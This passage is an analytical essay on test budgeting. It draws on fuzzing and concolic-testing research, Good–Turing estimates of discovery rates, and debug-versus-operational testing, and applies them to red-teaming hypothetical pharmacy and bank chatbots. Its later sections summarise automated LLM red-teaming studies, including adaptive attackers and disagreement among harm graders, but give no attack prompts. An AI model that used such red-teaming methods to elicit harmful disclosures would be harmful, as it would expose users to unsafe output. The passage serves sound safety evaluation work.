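Constant cost is the least realistic assumption for software tools. One systematic method, concolic execution, runs a program on an actual input, records the condition at each branch, and solves for inputs that would take other branches. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Send Hardest Problems My Way*, timed it on 118 programs from a security competition. Runs took from 18 to 3,600 seconds, with an average of 1,790. A fuzzing run took 0.0024 seconds on average, so the average concolic run took about 750,000 times as long. At that ratio, even an ideal systematic method would be worth using for coverage only if the tester wanted to cover more than 99.99995% of the inputs.

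Concolic execution can still be worth the extra time when a group of inputs is very small. Böhme and Paul mention a branch that a program takes only if a certain variable equals 780,234. If the variable can take about 4.3 billion values, all equally likely, random tests at the speed of those fuzzing runs would need about 119 days on average to reach the branch. A single half-hour concolic run might reach it.

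*Towards Optimal Concolic Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents a strategy that doesn't need one fixed value of c. It estimates how much computation each technique would need for a particular path and picks the one that needs less. In the paper's experiments, a simplified version often did better than existing rules of thumb. Zhao and colleagues found that on their 118 programs the estimates took too long to be useful. Test runs fell from 417 a second to 2.6, and the strategy exposed vulnerabilities in 29 programs, compared with 67 for fuzzing alone.

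Concolic tools have improved since then. *It's Not You, It's Me*, by Dresel, Payer and colleagues, still describes them as considerably slower than fuzzers. But their tool, SymCTS, covered at least as much code as established fuzzers on a few benchmark programs, without a fuzzer's help.

A human designer's costs vary as well. An expert may write the first ten questions in an hour and then need an hour for each further idea. The model uses the average cost over the whole budget, so an expert who is worth hiring for a day can be too expensive for a month.

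#### Generators that aren't random

The random tester in the model draws every input with equal probability. Böhme and Paul think it unlikely that any existing test generator does this, and a language model certainly doesn't. The limit for finding errors still applies if the draws are independent and the tester replaces each group's size with the probability that the generator writes a test in that group. The coverage limit no longer holds, because the generator may almost never write a test in a large group. If it never writes one in a failing group, no number of automated tests will expose that group's error, and the break-even price for finding it by other means has no upper limit.

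The population of inputs also has to be chosen sensibly. Almost every random string of characters is invalid as an XML file, a common format for structured data. A single random test could therefore "cover" over 99.9% of the possible strings while checking only that the program rejects invalid files. Böhme and Paul suggest limiting both testers to valid inputs. For the pharmacy team, that means comparing the expert with a generator that writes plausible customer questions.

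#### Choosing which group comes next

The systematic tester picks the next group at random from those it hasn't reached. A method that takes the largest groups first has a higher break-even ratio. In the worst case for 99% coverage, its first test would cover about 97% of the inputs, and it would then need to reach only about 63% of the small groups. Its break-even ratio would be about 58 instead of 37. Human designers tend to start with the groups where they suspect failures, rather than picking at random or by size.

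### Designers who aim at suspected failures

Böhme and Paul assume that the systematic tester has no idea which groups fail, so they don't analyse a tester who has suspicions. The calculation below extends their model and is not in their papers.

The probability that a systematic test finds an error equals the share of groups that fail. If a designer's tests find new errors h times as often, each can cost h times as much as a systematic test could and still match random testing. For example, if 2% of groups fail and 40% of the designer's tests expose a new error, h is 0.40/0.02, or 20. If a systematic test could cost twice as much as a random one, this designer's tests could cost 40 times as much as a random one.

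*Towards Concolic Testing for Hybrid Systems* (2016), which concerns systems that combine software with physical processes, gives the expected cost of finding a failing test as the cost of one test divided by the probability that it fails. A test that costs twenty times as much as another and is twenty times as likely to fail therefore has the same expected cost per failure.

Aiming also makes computationally intensive software tools more productive. Zhao and colleagues studied Driller, which started concolic execution whenever its fuzzer got stuck and then worked through the fuzzer's saved inputs one after another. In 1,709 concolic runs, it produced only 51 inputs that the fuzzer could use. Their own tool, DigFuzz, estimated how likely random inputs were to follow each path and reserved concolic execution for the least likely paths. On the same set of programs, concolic execution helped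 DigFuzz find 12 vulnerabilities and Driller find 5.

The designer's advantage shrinks as fewer failing groups remain to be found. With 1,000 groups and 20 errors, a designer who found a new error in 40% of tests would find all 20 in 50 tests. A real designer would slow down before then, because some of the failures would repeat errors already found.

The pharmacy team's $10,000 buys 40,000 automated tests or 66 designed ones. Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 groups of questions, 20 of which fail regardless of their size, and the automated tests reach groups in proportion to their size. The expert hits a failing group in 40% of tests, with each of the 20 equally likely every time. The expected numbers of distinct errors are:

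| Tests | Equal groups | Most unequal groups in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 random tests | 20 | 5 |
| 66 systematic tests in random order | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 66 designed tests with a 40% hit rate | 15 | 15 |

The expert's skill and price are the same in both columns. The automated tests find everything when the groups are equal, so paying for the expert is a waste of money. But the expert finds three times as many errors as the automated tests when the groups are very unequal. The ideal systematic tester does badly in both cases because, at $150 a test, it can reach only 66 of the 1,000 groups.

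The 40% must refer to errors spread across the failing groups. If most of the expert's failures come from the same two causes, h soon falls close to zero. It can also start below 1 if the expert suspects the wrong things. If the expert mostly suspects errors in popular topics, the automated tests would probably have found the same errors for much less money.

The team can't calculate h directly, because it doesn't know how many groups there are or how many of them fail. But it can record how often the expert's tests and the automated tests expose a new type of failure, and what each new type costs to find.

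## When to switch from generated to designed tests

A team that keeps these records can spend each further dollar on whichever kind of test finds more new failure types per dollar. The expected cost of finding a new type is the price of one test divided by the probability that it exposes one. If automated tests cost $0.25 each and one in 100 exposes a new type, a new type costs $25. If designed tests cost $150 each and 40% expose a new type, a new type costs $375. The pharmacy team should therefore keep generating tests until only one in 1,500 exposes a new type, at which point a new type costs $375 with either kind of test.

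If a share y of designed tests expose a new type, a team should switch when the discovery rate of automated tests falls below y/c. For the pharmacy team, that threshold is 0.4/600, or 1 in 1,500.

Money the team has already spent doesn't affect the decision to switch. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a cost per iteration, a cost of managing each bug and a one-time cost of setting up the infrastructure. The set-up cost matters when a team decides whether to build a generator, but not when it decides whether to keep running one. The cost of filing and fixing a bug doesn't affect the decision either if it is the same for both kinds of test.

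### The hybrid algorithm

Böhme and Paul built this rule into a hybrid of random and systematic testing. In their model, a new group of inputs always costs the systematic tester c units of time, while it costs the random tester one unit for every test up to the next discovery. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw an input at random and run it.
2. If no earlier test reached its group, record the time.
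3. Fit an exponential curve to the recorded times and use it to predict the wait for the next new group.
4. If the predicted wait is no longer than c, go back to step 1. Otherwise, switch to systematic testing for all the remaining groups.

Some earlier combined methods simply switched after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds.

The expected wait grows with every random discovery, so once it exceeds c, it stays above c. The hybrid therefore uses whichever method is expected to be faster for each group, and on average reaches any given number of groups at least as fast as either method alone. The proof assumes that c is known and constant, that switching takes no time, and that the systematic tester skips groups the random tests have already reached. An expert can skip those groups only by starting with a list of the failures the generator has found.

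Suppose there are 1,000 equal groups and c is 100. After random tests have reached j groups, the next new group takes 1,000/(1,000 − j) tests on average. This equals 100 when j is 990, so the tester should switch with ten groups left. Switching at other points gives these expected costs for reaching all 1,000 groups:

| Groups reached before switching | Random tests | Systematic tests | Total cost |
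| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (systematic only) | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 900 | 2,298 | 10,000 | 12,298 |
| 990 | 4,557 | 1,000 | 5,557 |
| 999 | 6,485 | 100 | 6,585 |
| 1,000 (random only) | 7,485 | 0 | 7,485 |

The best total is about 5,560 units, a quarter less than for random testing alone. Switching 90 groups too early more than doubles the total, while switching nine groups too late adds less than a fifth. Switching late adds so little only because the groups are equal in size. If the last group held less than a millionth of the inputs, random testing would need more than a million tests on average to reach it, while a systematic test would still take 100 units.

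Böhme and Paul tried the hybrid in the simulations described earlier, with c set to 5. They used a simpler rule than the fitted curve and switched when the time since the last discovery exceeded c × c, or 25 units. For three of the four distributions of group size, the hybrid was better than either component method at both covering inputs and finding errors. For the most unequal distribution, it found errors about as fast as the better method, but its coverage was slightly lower for a while.

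The lag probably occurs because the trigger is based on the number of groups, while coverage is based on the number of inputs. Some fairly large groups were probably still undiscovered when the hybrid switched. Random tests tend to reach the largest of these next, but the systematic tester picks among the remaining groups regardless of size. A team that cares mainly about coverage should therefore switch later than one that wants a list of failure types.

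### Estimating the discovery rate

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how long the next one will take. In *STADS* (software testing and analysis as discovery of species), Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, AFL's inputs had taken 4,944 distinct paths through the code, the latest found about 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, AFL had found only about 150 more, but the latest was 31 seconds old. A tester relying on this measure might have stopped at 12 hours but continued at 24, although discoveries had become much rarer. Estimates based on the latest wait changed by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. Using the median of the last 11 waits still left swings of one to three orders of magnitude.

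Böhme instead uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War and which I. J. Good later published. It needs two numbers, the number of tests run, n, and the number of types that exactly one test has exposed, f₁:

discovery rate ≈ f₁/n

This works because any of the n tests, had it come last, would have been a discovery only if no other test had exposed the same type. Exactly f₁ of the n tests meet this condition.

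Let pᵢ be the probability that one automated test exposes type i. After n tests, the chance that the next one exposes a new type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), and dividing it by n gives the chance that test n exposes a new type. The tester can therefore estimate this chance from the count of types seen once, without knowing how many types there are or how common each one is.

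For libjpeg-turbo, the estimate moved in the right direction:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery rate | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

These figures are roughly consistent. If the discovery rate fell exponentially between the two readings, AFL would have found about 170 new paths in those 12 hours, which is close to the actual count of about 150.

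Estimating how many types remain is harder. *STADS* uses the Chao1 estimator, which also takes f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice, and estimates the number still missing as about f₁²/(2f₂). After 12 hours the estimate was about 1,430 missing paths, but AFL found only about 450 more in the remaining six and a half days. The decision to switch depends on the discovery rate, so a team doesn't need this less reliable estimate.

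AFL never crashed libjpeg-turbo during the week. Böhme shows that the rate of discovering new paths still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because such an input would count as a new type. A team that has found no failures can use this limit if it has another reliable way to sort its tests into types, which is easier with paths through code than with conversations.

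### Generators that change during the run

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the probability of each type stays the same throughout the run. AFL breaks this assumption because it saves inputs that reach something new and then makes variations of them. Böhme argues that the resulting bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer. He tested the estimates in a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs and found them reasonably accurate, with accuracy improving as the runs got longer.

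Early in a run, the extrapolation error can be large. Ten minutes into the test of libjpeg-turbo, AFL's inputs had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. *STADS* extrapolated to 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptation. A tester who had given up on AFL after ten minutes would have missed that jump. The wait for a discovery can therefore get shorter with an adaptive generator, which is impossible in Böhme and Paul's model. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) lists as an open problem the development of statistical methods for cases where the current assumptions fail.

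A language model that learns during testing may change more than AFL does. The generator that Perez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning came to use the word "invisible" in most of its questions. Types that it exposed only once, early in training, could then inflate the estimate, because the generator had stopped asking the kinds of questions that exposed them. One safeguard is to stop training, generate a new batch of tests, and count the types that exactly one test in the batch exposed and no earlier test did. Dividing that count by the batch size gives the current discovery rate.

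The same adjustment works when an expert tests alongside the generator. If the generator has exposed a type once and the expert has also found it, the team should leave it out of f₁, because finding it again would add nothing to the list.

### A priced example

Suppose a bank is testing its own chatbot. An automated test costs $0.05, including the cost of checking reported failures, and a designed test costs $300. The bank runs 10,000 automated tests for $500, and 20 failure types turn up exactly once. The estimated discovery rate is 20/10,000, or 1 in 500, so finding the next new type with automated tests should cost about $25. One designed test in five exposes a new type, so finding one that way costs $1,500 on average. The bank should continue with automated tests.

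The switch point comes when an automated discovery also costs $1,500, which at $0.05 per test means one new type per 30,000 tests. A run of 10,000 tests is too short to measure a rate that low. At the switch point, runs of that length would average a third of a type seen exactly once, and 72% of them would have none. Those runs would give an estimated discovery rate of zero, which would make automated discoveries look infinitely expensive. But a run with no such types is also consistent with a discovery rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at which a new type costs only $167.

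A run of 300,000 generated tests at the switch-point rate would contain about ten types seen only once, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. It would cost $15,000, the price of 50 designed tests. The bank doesn't need this much precision, because both kinds of test find new types at about the same cost near the switch point, so switching somewhat early or late makes little difference. It would waste much more money if a short run happened to end with a stretch without new types and the bank stopped generated testing while each new type still cost only $25 to find.

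The yield of designed tests is uncertain too. If the "one in five" comes from two discoveries in ten tests, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 56%, which corresponds to a cost of $12,000 to $540 per new type. The yield will also fall as the expert runs out of ideas. At one discovery in 50 tests, each discovery costs $15,000, and the bank may do better to restart the generator. Böhme and Paul's tester switches only once because its systematic tests never become less productive.

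Errors in grading and grouping matter more for f₁ than for most other figures, because a false alarm often looks like a type that only one test has exposed, and splitting one cause into several types has a similar effect. If 8 of the bank's 20 types were mistakes, the next discovery would cost $42 instead of $25. Having a person recheck all 20 is a cheap way to catch such mistakes.

### Each new type costs more than the last

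How soon the bank reaches the switch point depends on how common the remaining failure types are. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how discoveries slow down in real programs. They used more than four years of processor time to test nearly 300 open-source programs. LibFuzzer, a fuzzer developed at Google, ran four times for six hours on each of 263 programs, and 20 times on each of another 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. AFL, another fuzzer, tested six more programs, most of them for four days at a time.

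Böhme and Falk estimated what additional machines would achieve by rescaling the recorded times, treating a six-hour run on one machine as a 45-minute run on eight. This assumes that the machines share all their results instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. For the programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating additional vulnerabilities to doublings explained 97–99% of the variation, and the fit was similar for crashes across the 263 programs. Adding machines was much more effective at speeding up the same discoveries than at producing new ones. On the programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

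Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. If 2.5 million machines then found five more critical bugs in a month, 250 million machines would find at most another five.

The pattern differed for three of the six programs that AFL tested, with each doubling adding fewer and fewer of the inputs that AFL saves as interesting. Coverage of one of them, libxml2, suddenly increased late in the run. When Böhme and Falk extended the libxml2 runs to three months, they found two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling. A discovery rate that has fallen can therefore recover, at least with an adaptive fuzzer.

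Böhme and Falk attribute the steady gain per doubling to how widely the types vary in frequency. A few types are very common, many are very rare, and their frequencies span many orders of magnitude, so each doubling of the number of tests makes it feasible to find another set of types. They note that the law doesn't hold if all types are equally common or if there is only one.

If the bank's failures follow this law, its discovery rate will halve each time the number of tests doubles:

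| Automated tests so far | Money spent | Discovery rate | Cost of the next new type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $500 | 1 in 500 | $25 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $250 |
| 600,000 | $30,000 | 1 in 30,000 | $1,500 |

Between the first and last rows, the bank would find about 80 more types at an average cost of about $360.

Suppose instead that the chatbot has 54 failure types and each automated test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing any given one. The first 10,000 tests would again leave about 20 types seen once and about ten seen twice. But the bank would reach the switch point after about 51,000 tests, having spent $2,550 instead of $30,000. The bank therefore can't tell from the first run when to switch, and has to keep updating its estimate. *STADS* cites advice from ecologists to extrapolate no further than twice the size of the existing sample, so it would be reasonable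 to make a new estimate each time the number of tests doubles.

### What the generator can't reach

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the tests that this generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce an input that exposes a certain failure type, the discovery rate can fall to zero while that type remains in the system.

Böhme gives examples from fuzzing. A fuzzer that writes only valid files can't expose an error that needs an invalid one, and a fuzzer with a maximum file size can't expose an error that needs a larger file. Most fuzzers also don't vary the program's environment, such as the operating system or the date. Ecologists have the same problem with a net that lets small animals through, or a light trap that doesn't attract some species. *STADS* reports that AFL had found 97.9% of the paths in libjpeg-turbo after a day, but this counts only the paths that AFL could reach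 from its starting files.

The estimate misses some failures even though the generator reaches the faulty code. Fioraldi (2020), in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants*, points out that a fuzzer can stop covering new code without producing the combination of values that triggers a bug. If the team sorts inputs into types by the code they execute, the rate of discovering new types falls towards zero even if such bugs remain.

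The blind spot also makes a low rate weaker evidence of security. *Assurances in Software Testing* describes the Good–Turing figure as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. An attacker who uses a different method may find vulnerabilities that the tester's generator could never expose.

The bank's generator might write only single questions in English. It would then miss any failure that requires a long conversation, a photograph of a bank statement or a switch into Spanish. A different generator might find some of these failures, but someone has to notice that the current tests don't cover them.

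This is a reason to pay for some designed tests from the start. If the generator can reach a failure type, the bank gains by waiting, because it may find for $25 what an expert would find for $1,500. Otherwise, waiting saves nothing and leaves less time for repairs. The early designed tests should focus on inputs the generator is unlikely to produce. They also give the bank its first estimate of how often designed tests expose new failure types, which it needs to calculate a switch point.

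A few designed tests can also show whether the generator has a large blind spot. The expert should choose these tests without seeing what the generator has found and without deliberately avoiding the kinds of input it writes. Suppose ten such tests cost $3,000 and expose four failure types. If the generator could not find half of the types that the expert tends to find, there would be only about a 6% chance that it could find all four. Seeing all four in the generator's results would therefore be mild evidence against a blind spot that large. If only one of the four appears there and the generator's discovery rate is already low, the bank should change the generator or move money to designed tests well before a new automated discovery costs $1,500.

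## What a failure is worth

The switching rule counts failure types, so a type that few customers ever meet counts as much as one that hundreds meet every day. Suppose the bank's chatbot has 21 failure types. One makes it give the wrong opening hours and affects one use in 1,000. The other 20 each affect one use in ten million. Fixing the opening hours lowers the failure rate by 0.001, which is 500 times the 0.000002 reduction from fixing all 20 rare types.

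Now suppose each rare failure shows a customer someone else's account details, and does 10,000 times the harm of a wrong opening time. If one wrong opening time is 1 unit of harm, the rare types cause an average of 0.000002 × 10,000 = 0.02 units per use, and wrong opening times cause 0.001. The order reverses, and fixing the rare types is worth 20 times as much as fixing the opening times. The value of a repair is the frequency of the failure multiplied by the harm it does each time, and failures per dollar doesn't measure either one.

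### Hunting for failures or sampling real use

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of improving a program. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause them or by working through the program's features or code. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the operational distribution, which is the mix that real users present, and sees which ones fail. An expert's designed tests are usually debug tests, and so are questions from a generator trained to provoke failures. A script that replays a random sample of customers' past questions does operational testing.

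The rate of a failure type, q, is the probability that an input drawn from the operational distribution triggers it. If no input triggers two types, the program's failure rate, θ, is the sum of these rates. The program's reliability over N uses is (1 − θ)^N, the chance that none of them fails. If θ is 0.001, the chance of 1,000 uses without a failure is 37%.

Most earlier comparisons had asked how likely a set of tests was to expose at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues asked how reliable the program would be once the testers had repaired everything the tests exposed. This is the delivered reliability. In their model, an operational test exposes failure type i with probability qᵢ and a debug test exposes it with probability dᵢ. A type that survives T tests still contributes qᵢ to the failure rate, so with m types the expected failure rate after repairs is:

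operational testing: q₁(1 − q₁)^T + … + qₘ(1 − qₘ)^T

debug testing: q₁(1 − d₁)^T + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)^T

The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes the whole failure type without causing new failures. The assumption about repairs is doubtful for chatbots, since retraining one to correct some answers can change others.

With a single failure type and equal prices, debug testing is better when d is greater than q. If a debug test costs c times as much as an operational one, and both probabilities are small, d must be more than c times q. The bank pays $300 for a designed test and $0.05 for an automated one, so c is 6,000. For a failure that affects one use in ten million, designed tests are the better buy if each has more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of exposing it. Designed tests are a poor buy for finding the wrong opening hours, because the price of one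 also covers 6,000 automated tests that resemble real use, which together have a 99.8% chance of exposing the error.

With several failure types, debug testing is sure to be better at equal prices only if it is better at exposing every one of them. Suppose a debug test has a 1% chance of exposing each of the bank's 20 rare types and no chance of exposing the wrong opening hours. The expected results of 500 tests are:

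| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure types found | 19.9 | 0.4 |
| Reduction in the failure rate | 0.2% | 39% |
| Reduction in harm, if rare failures are 10,000 times worse | 95% | 2% |

Frankl and colleagues call the situation in the first two rows the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures but users hardly notice a difference. The third row goes beyond their main analysis, in which they judge a failure type only by its frequency. They note that their results could be applied separately to each severity level.

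The better method can also depend on the number of tests. In one of their examples, one failure type affects 1 use in 1,000 and 19 others each affect 1 in 10,000. The debug tester divides the tests equally among 20 groups of inputs, each containing one type, and is good at exposing the common type but very bad at exposing the others. After 400 tests, the failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two methods tie at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing, because debug testing has fixed almost nothing except the common type. Frankl and colleagues admit that this case looks contrived and that debug testing's early lead is small.

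They also considered a tester who can make some types easier to expose only by making others harder to expose. A tester with a single test should focus entirely on the type with the highest rate. With more tests, the tester should give more attention to the less common types, and eventually about equal attention to all of them. The same algebra applies if each type's rate is multiplied by its harm, so a team that can afford only a few designed tests should aim them at the type with the largest product of frequency and harm.

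### Better on average, but less consistent

A method that gives a lower failure rate on average may be less likely to meet a particular target. Frankl and colleagues give the example of a program with one failure type that affects 1% of uses and five that each affect 0.1%, for a total of 1.5%. To reach a target of 1% or less, testers must find either the 1% type or all five smaller ones. Both methods get six tests. The debug tester runs one for each type, with a 50% chance of finding each small type and a 1% chance of finding the large one. After repairs, the failure rate averages 1.24% with debug testing and 1.44% with operational testing, but debug testing reaches the target 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for operational testing.

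Pizza and Strigini's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (1998) added another source of variation, testers' uncertainty before testing about which faults a program contains. In their main example, a program may have up to 10 large faults, each present with probability 10% and affecting 1 use in 500, and up to 20 small faults, each present with probability 90% and affecting 1 in 50,000. A debug test is equally good at exposing either kind.

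Both methods reduce the average failure rate from 0.00236 to 0.00026 after 16,384 tests, but about 10% of debug-tested programs still have a large fault, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones. After 32,768 tests, the average failure rate is about seven times lower with debug testing. Yet 1.2% of debug-tested programs still have a large fault and fail at least once in 500 uses, which is nearly as often as the average program failed before testing.

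Debug testing can leave large faults in a program even when the tester knows where every fault might be. Pizza and Strigini also modelled a debug tester who knows the location of all 52 possible faults in a program, but not which are present or how large they are. This tester resembles the ideal systematic tester in Böhme and Paul's model. After 40 tests, debug and operational testing are level on average, but 21% of the debug-tested programs still have a large fault, compared with 3.5% of the operationally tested ones. Twelve more debug tests would remove every remaining fault.

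A company that releases one chatbot may care more about avoiding a very bad result than about the average over many hypothetical chatbots. This is a reason to spend some of the budget on operational tests even when debug tests do better on average. Pizza and Strigini left out the cost of tests and thought that including it would favour operational testing further, since it is easier to automate. But consistency in their model means only that the failure rate is predictable. If a rare failure can be catastrophic, reliably removing the common failures does not make the harm predictable too.

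### Weighting failures by cost

Several researchers have added the cost of failure to the theory of random and partition testing. In *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993) extended Thayer, Lipow and Nelson's reliability model to include the cost of errors. They compared the two methods by how low an upper confidence bound each could put on that cost.

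A simplified calculation shows why the allocation of tests depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. As before, 90% of the pharmacy chatbot's questions concern orders and opening hours, 9% concern adults' doses and 1% concern children's doses. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm in the first group, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/1,000. But all the remaining failures could concern children's doses, so the average harm could be as high as 0.003 × 1,000, or 3 units per question.

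If the team tests each group separately and all nᵢ tests in a group pass, that group's failure rate is probably below about 3/nᵢ. Let pᵢ be the group's share of real questions and wᵢ the harm of one failure. The group's contribution to average harm is then below about 3pᵢwᵢ/nᵢ. To keep the largest of these limits as low as possible, the team should give each group tests in proportion to pᵢwᵢ:

| Allocation of 1,000 tests | Orders and hours | Adults' doses | Children's doses | Upper limit on average harm if all pass |
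| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 3.0 |
| Proportional to use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Nearly equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.09 |
| Proportional to use × harm | 45 | 452 | 503 | 0.06 |

Proportional sampling is never worse than random testing at exposing a failure, but here it gives almost no more assurance about harm. An equal split, which ignores both use and harm, does much better because it happens to put far more tests where failures do serious harm.

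Estimating average harm requires a different allocation. In *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, Gutjahr (1995) measures unreliability by the expected cost of failures under the operational distribution. He estimates it by importance sampling, which tests some inputs more often than users present them, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. If 36% of the tests concern children's doses but only 1% of real questions do, each failure found there counts for 1/36 of its cost. Gutjahr also derives the test distribution that gives the most precise estimate.

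For a simple division into groups, the variance is lowest when each group's share of the tests is proportional to pᵢwᵢ√θᵢ, where θᵢ is its failure rate. Suppose the pharmacy team guesses that the chatbot fails on 1% of questions about orders and opening hours and 0.01% of questions about doses. The best shares are then 32% for orders, 32% for opening hours and 36% for doses. If the guesses are right, 1,000 tests divided this way estimate average harm as precisely as 14,000 tests drawn at random from real use.

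The method needs rough failure rates before testing begins, so *Software dependability evaluation based on Markov usage models* (Gutjahr, 2000) uses prior information about each operation's failure probability and the loss a failure would cause. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every input that can fail has some chance of being tested.

### A different switch point

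Weights also affect when the bank should switch from automated to designed tests. Suppose its generator produces each kind of question as often as customers ask it, and its discoveries follow Böhme and Falk's law. The next new type of failure found after n tests then affects about 1 use in n on average. Between 10,000 and 600,000 tests, the cost of each discovery rises by a factor of 60 and its value falls by the same factor, so a dollar buys 1/3,600 as much reliability.

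If every type of failure counts equally, the bank should switch from automated tests to the expert after 600,000 tests. But suppose the types the expert finds affect one use in ten million and do 1,000 times as much harm each time they occur as those the generator finds. The bank should then switch after about 77,000 tests, when it has spent $3,900 instead of $30,000. At that point, an automated discovery costs about an eighth as much as one by the expert and prevents about an eighth as much harm. If the failures the expert finds are no more harmful each time than the generator's, the bank should switch after about 2.4 million tests, at a cost of roughly $122,000. The bank can't decide when to switch without estimating harm, and a rough estimate is better than assuming that all types matter equally.

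### Rare and severe failures of AI systems

Generated prompts that resemble ordinary use are a cheap way to find and measure common failures, but a very expensive way to find rare ones. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one use in ten million, the bank would need about 30 million such prompts, at a cost of $1.5 million. If each designed test had a 1% chance of exposing that failure, 300 tests would be enough and would cost $90,000. A generator aimed at account privacy might find the failure for less.

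Frankl and colleagues consider debug testing the only hope of finding the remaining failures in software that must almost never fail, but it can't demonstrate that the software has become reliable enough. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends importance sampling, the technique that Gutjahr used, for AI systems that act in the physical world. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that a method of this kind produced more accurate estimates than the baselines on four sample problems.

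The bank could do the same if it knew how often customers ask about other people's accounts. Suppose 1 use in 100,000 is such a question, and 300 of these questions, chosen at random, all pass. The failure rate for these questions is then probably below 1%, so they add less than one in ten million to the overall failure rate.

#### Severity scores in red-teaming

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) weights red-team findings by severity. Financial experts and language models produced 989 prompts covering seven areas of risk. Three model judges label each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure, and a reply counts as harmful only if at least two judges agree. They also rate harmful replies as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

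The penalty for a harmful reply is proportional to the share of judges who call it harmful, multiplied by the average weight those judges give it. If all three judges rate the harm as high, the reply gets the full penalty. If only two call it harmful and both rate the harm as low, it gets 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9 of the full penalty. A legal or ethical disclaimer reduces the penalty. Safe alternatives raise the model's score, and disagreement between the judges separately lowers it.

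Dimino and colleagues found that more randomness in a model's choice of words, and longer conversations with an attacker who adapted to its replies, made harmful disclosures more frequent and more severe. A success rate would have shown only the increase in frequency. But their score counts a severe disclosure at most three times as much as a mild one, other things being equal. That may be enough to rank models on similar failures, but it couldn't represent the bank's example, where one failure is 10,000 times as bad as another. The score also averages over the prompts in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure the harm customers would experience.

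Such scores are judgements, and there is good evidence that judgements of harm vary. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two language models. The attack's success rate on a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. One grader gave Llama-2 the higher rate (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama-3), while another gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2). A human annotator found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Even with a single grader, the rate can depend heavily on which scores count as successes. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

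These graders only had to decide whether a reply was harmful, which is presumably easier than deciding how harmful it was. Some of their disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest is harder to settle because the graders applied different ideas of harm, and the human labels came from one person using one written standard.

Counting failures without weighting them by severity is also a judgement, because it gives every failure a weight of 1, and for the bank it is a bad one. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the grader against a small set of human labels, and reporting its prompt, version and cutoff. They also suggest using more than one grader when comparing models or attacks. A team can likewise publish its severity weights and repeat the calculation with other plausible values.

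The team often doesn't need an exact weight. The bank should fix its 20 rare failure types first if each failure does more than 500 times the harm of a wrong opening time, assuming the repairs cost the same overall. The decision is the same whether its staff put the figure at 5,000 or 50,000. But if their estimates range from 100 to 1,000, the bank should find out more about the harm before it pays for more tests.

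## What tests cost in AI evaluation

The pharmacy's and the bank's automated tests cost a few cents each because their chatbots only have to answer a question. Many AI evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. One attempt at such a task can cost more than hiring an expert for an hour. Both designed and automated tests include this cost, so the ratio of a designed test's cost to an automated test's cost can be much smaller for an agent than for a chatbot.

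### Running a test

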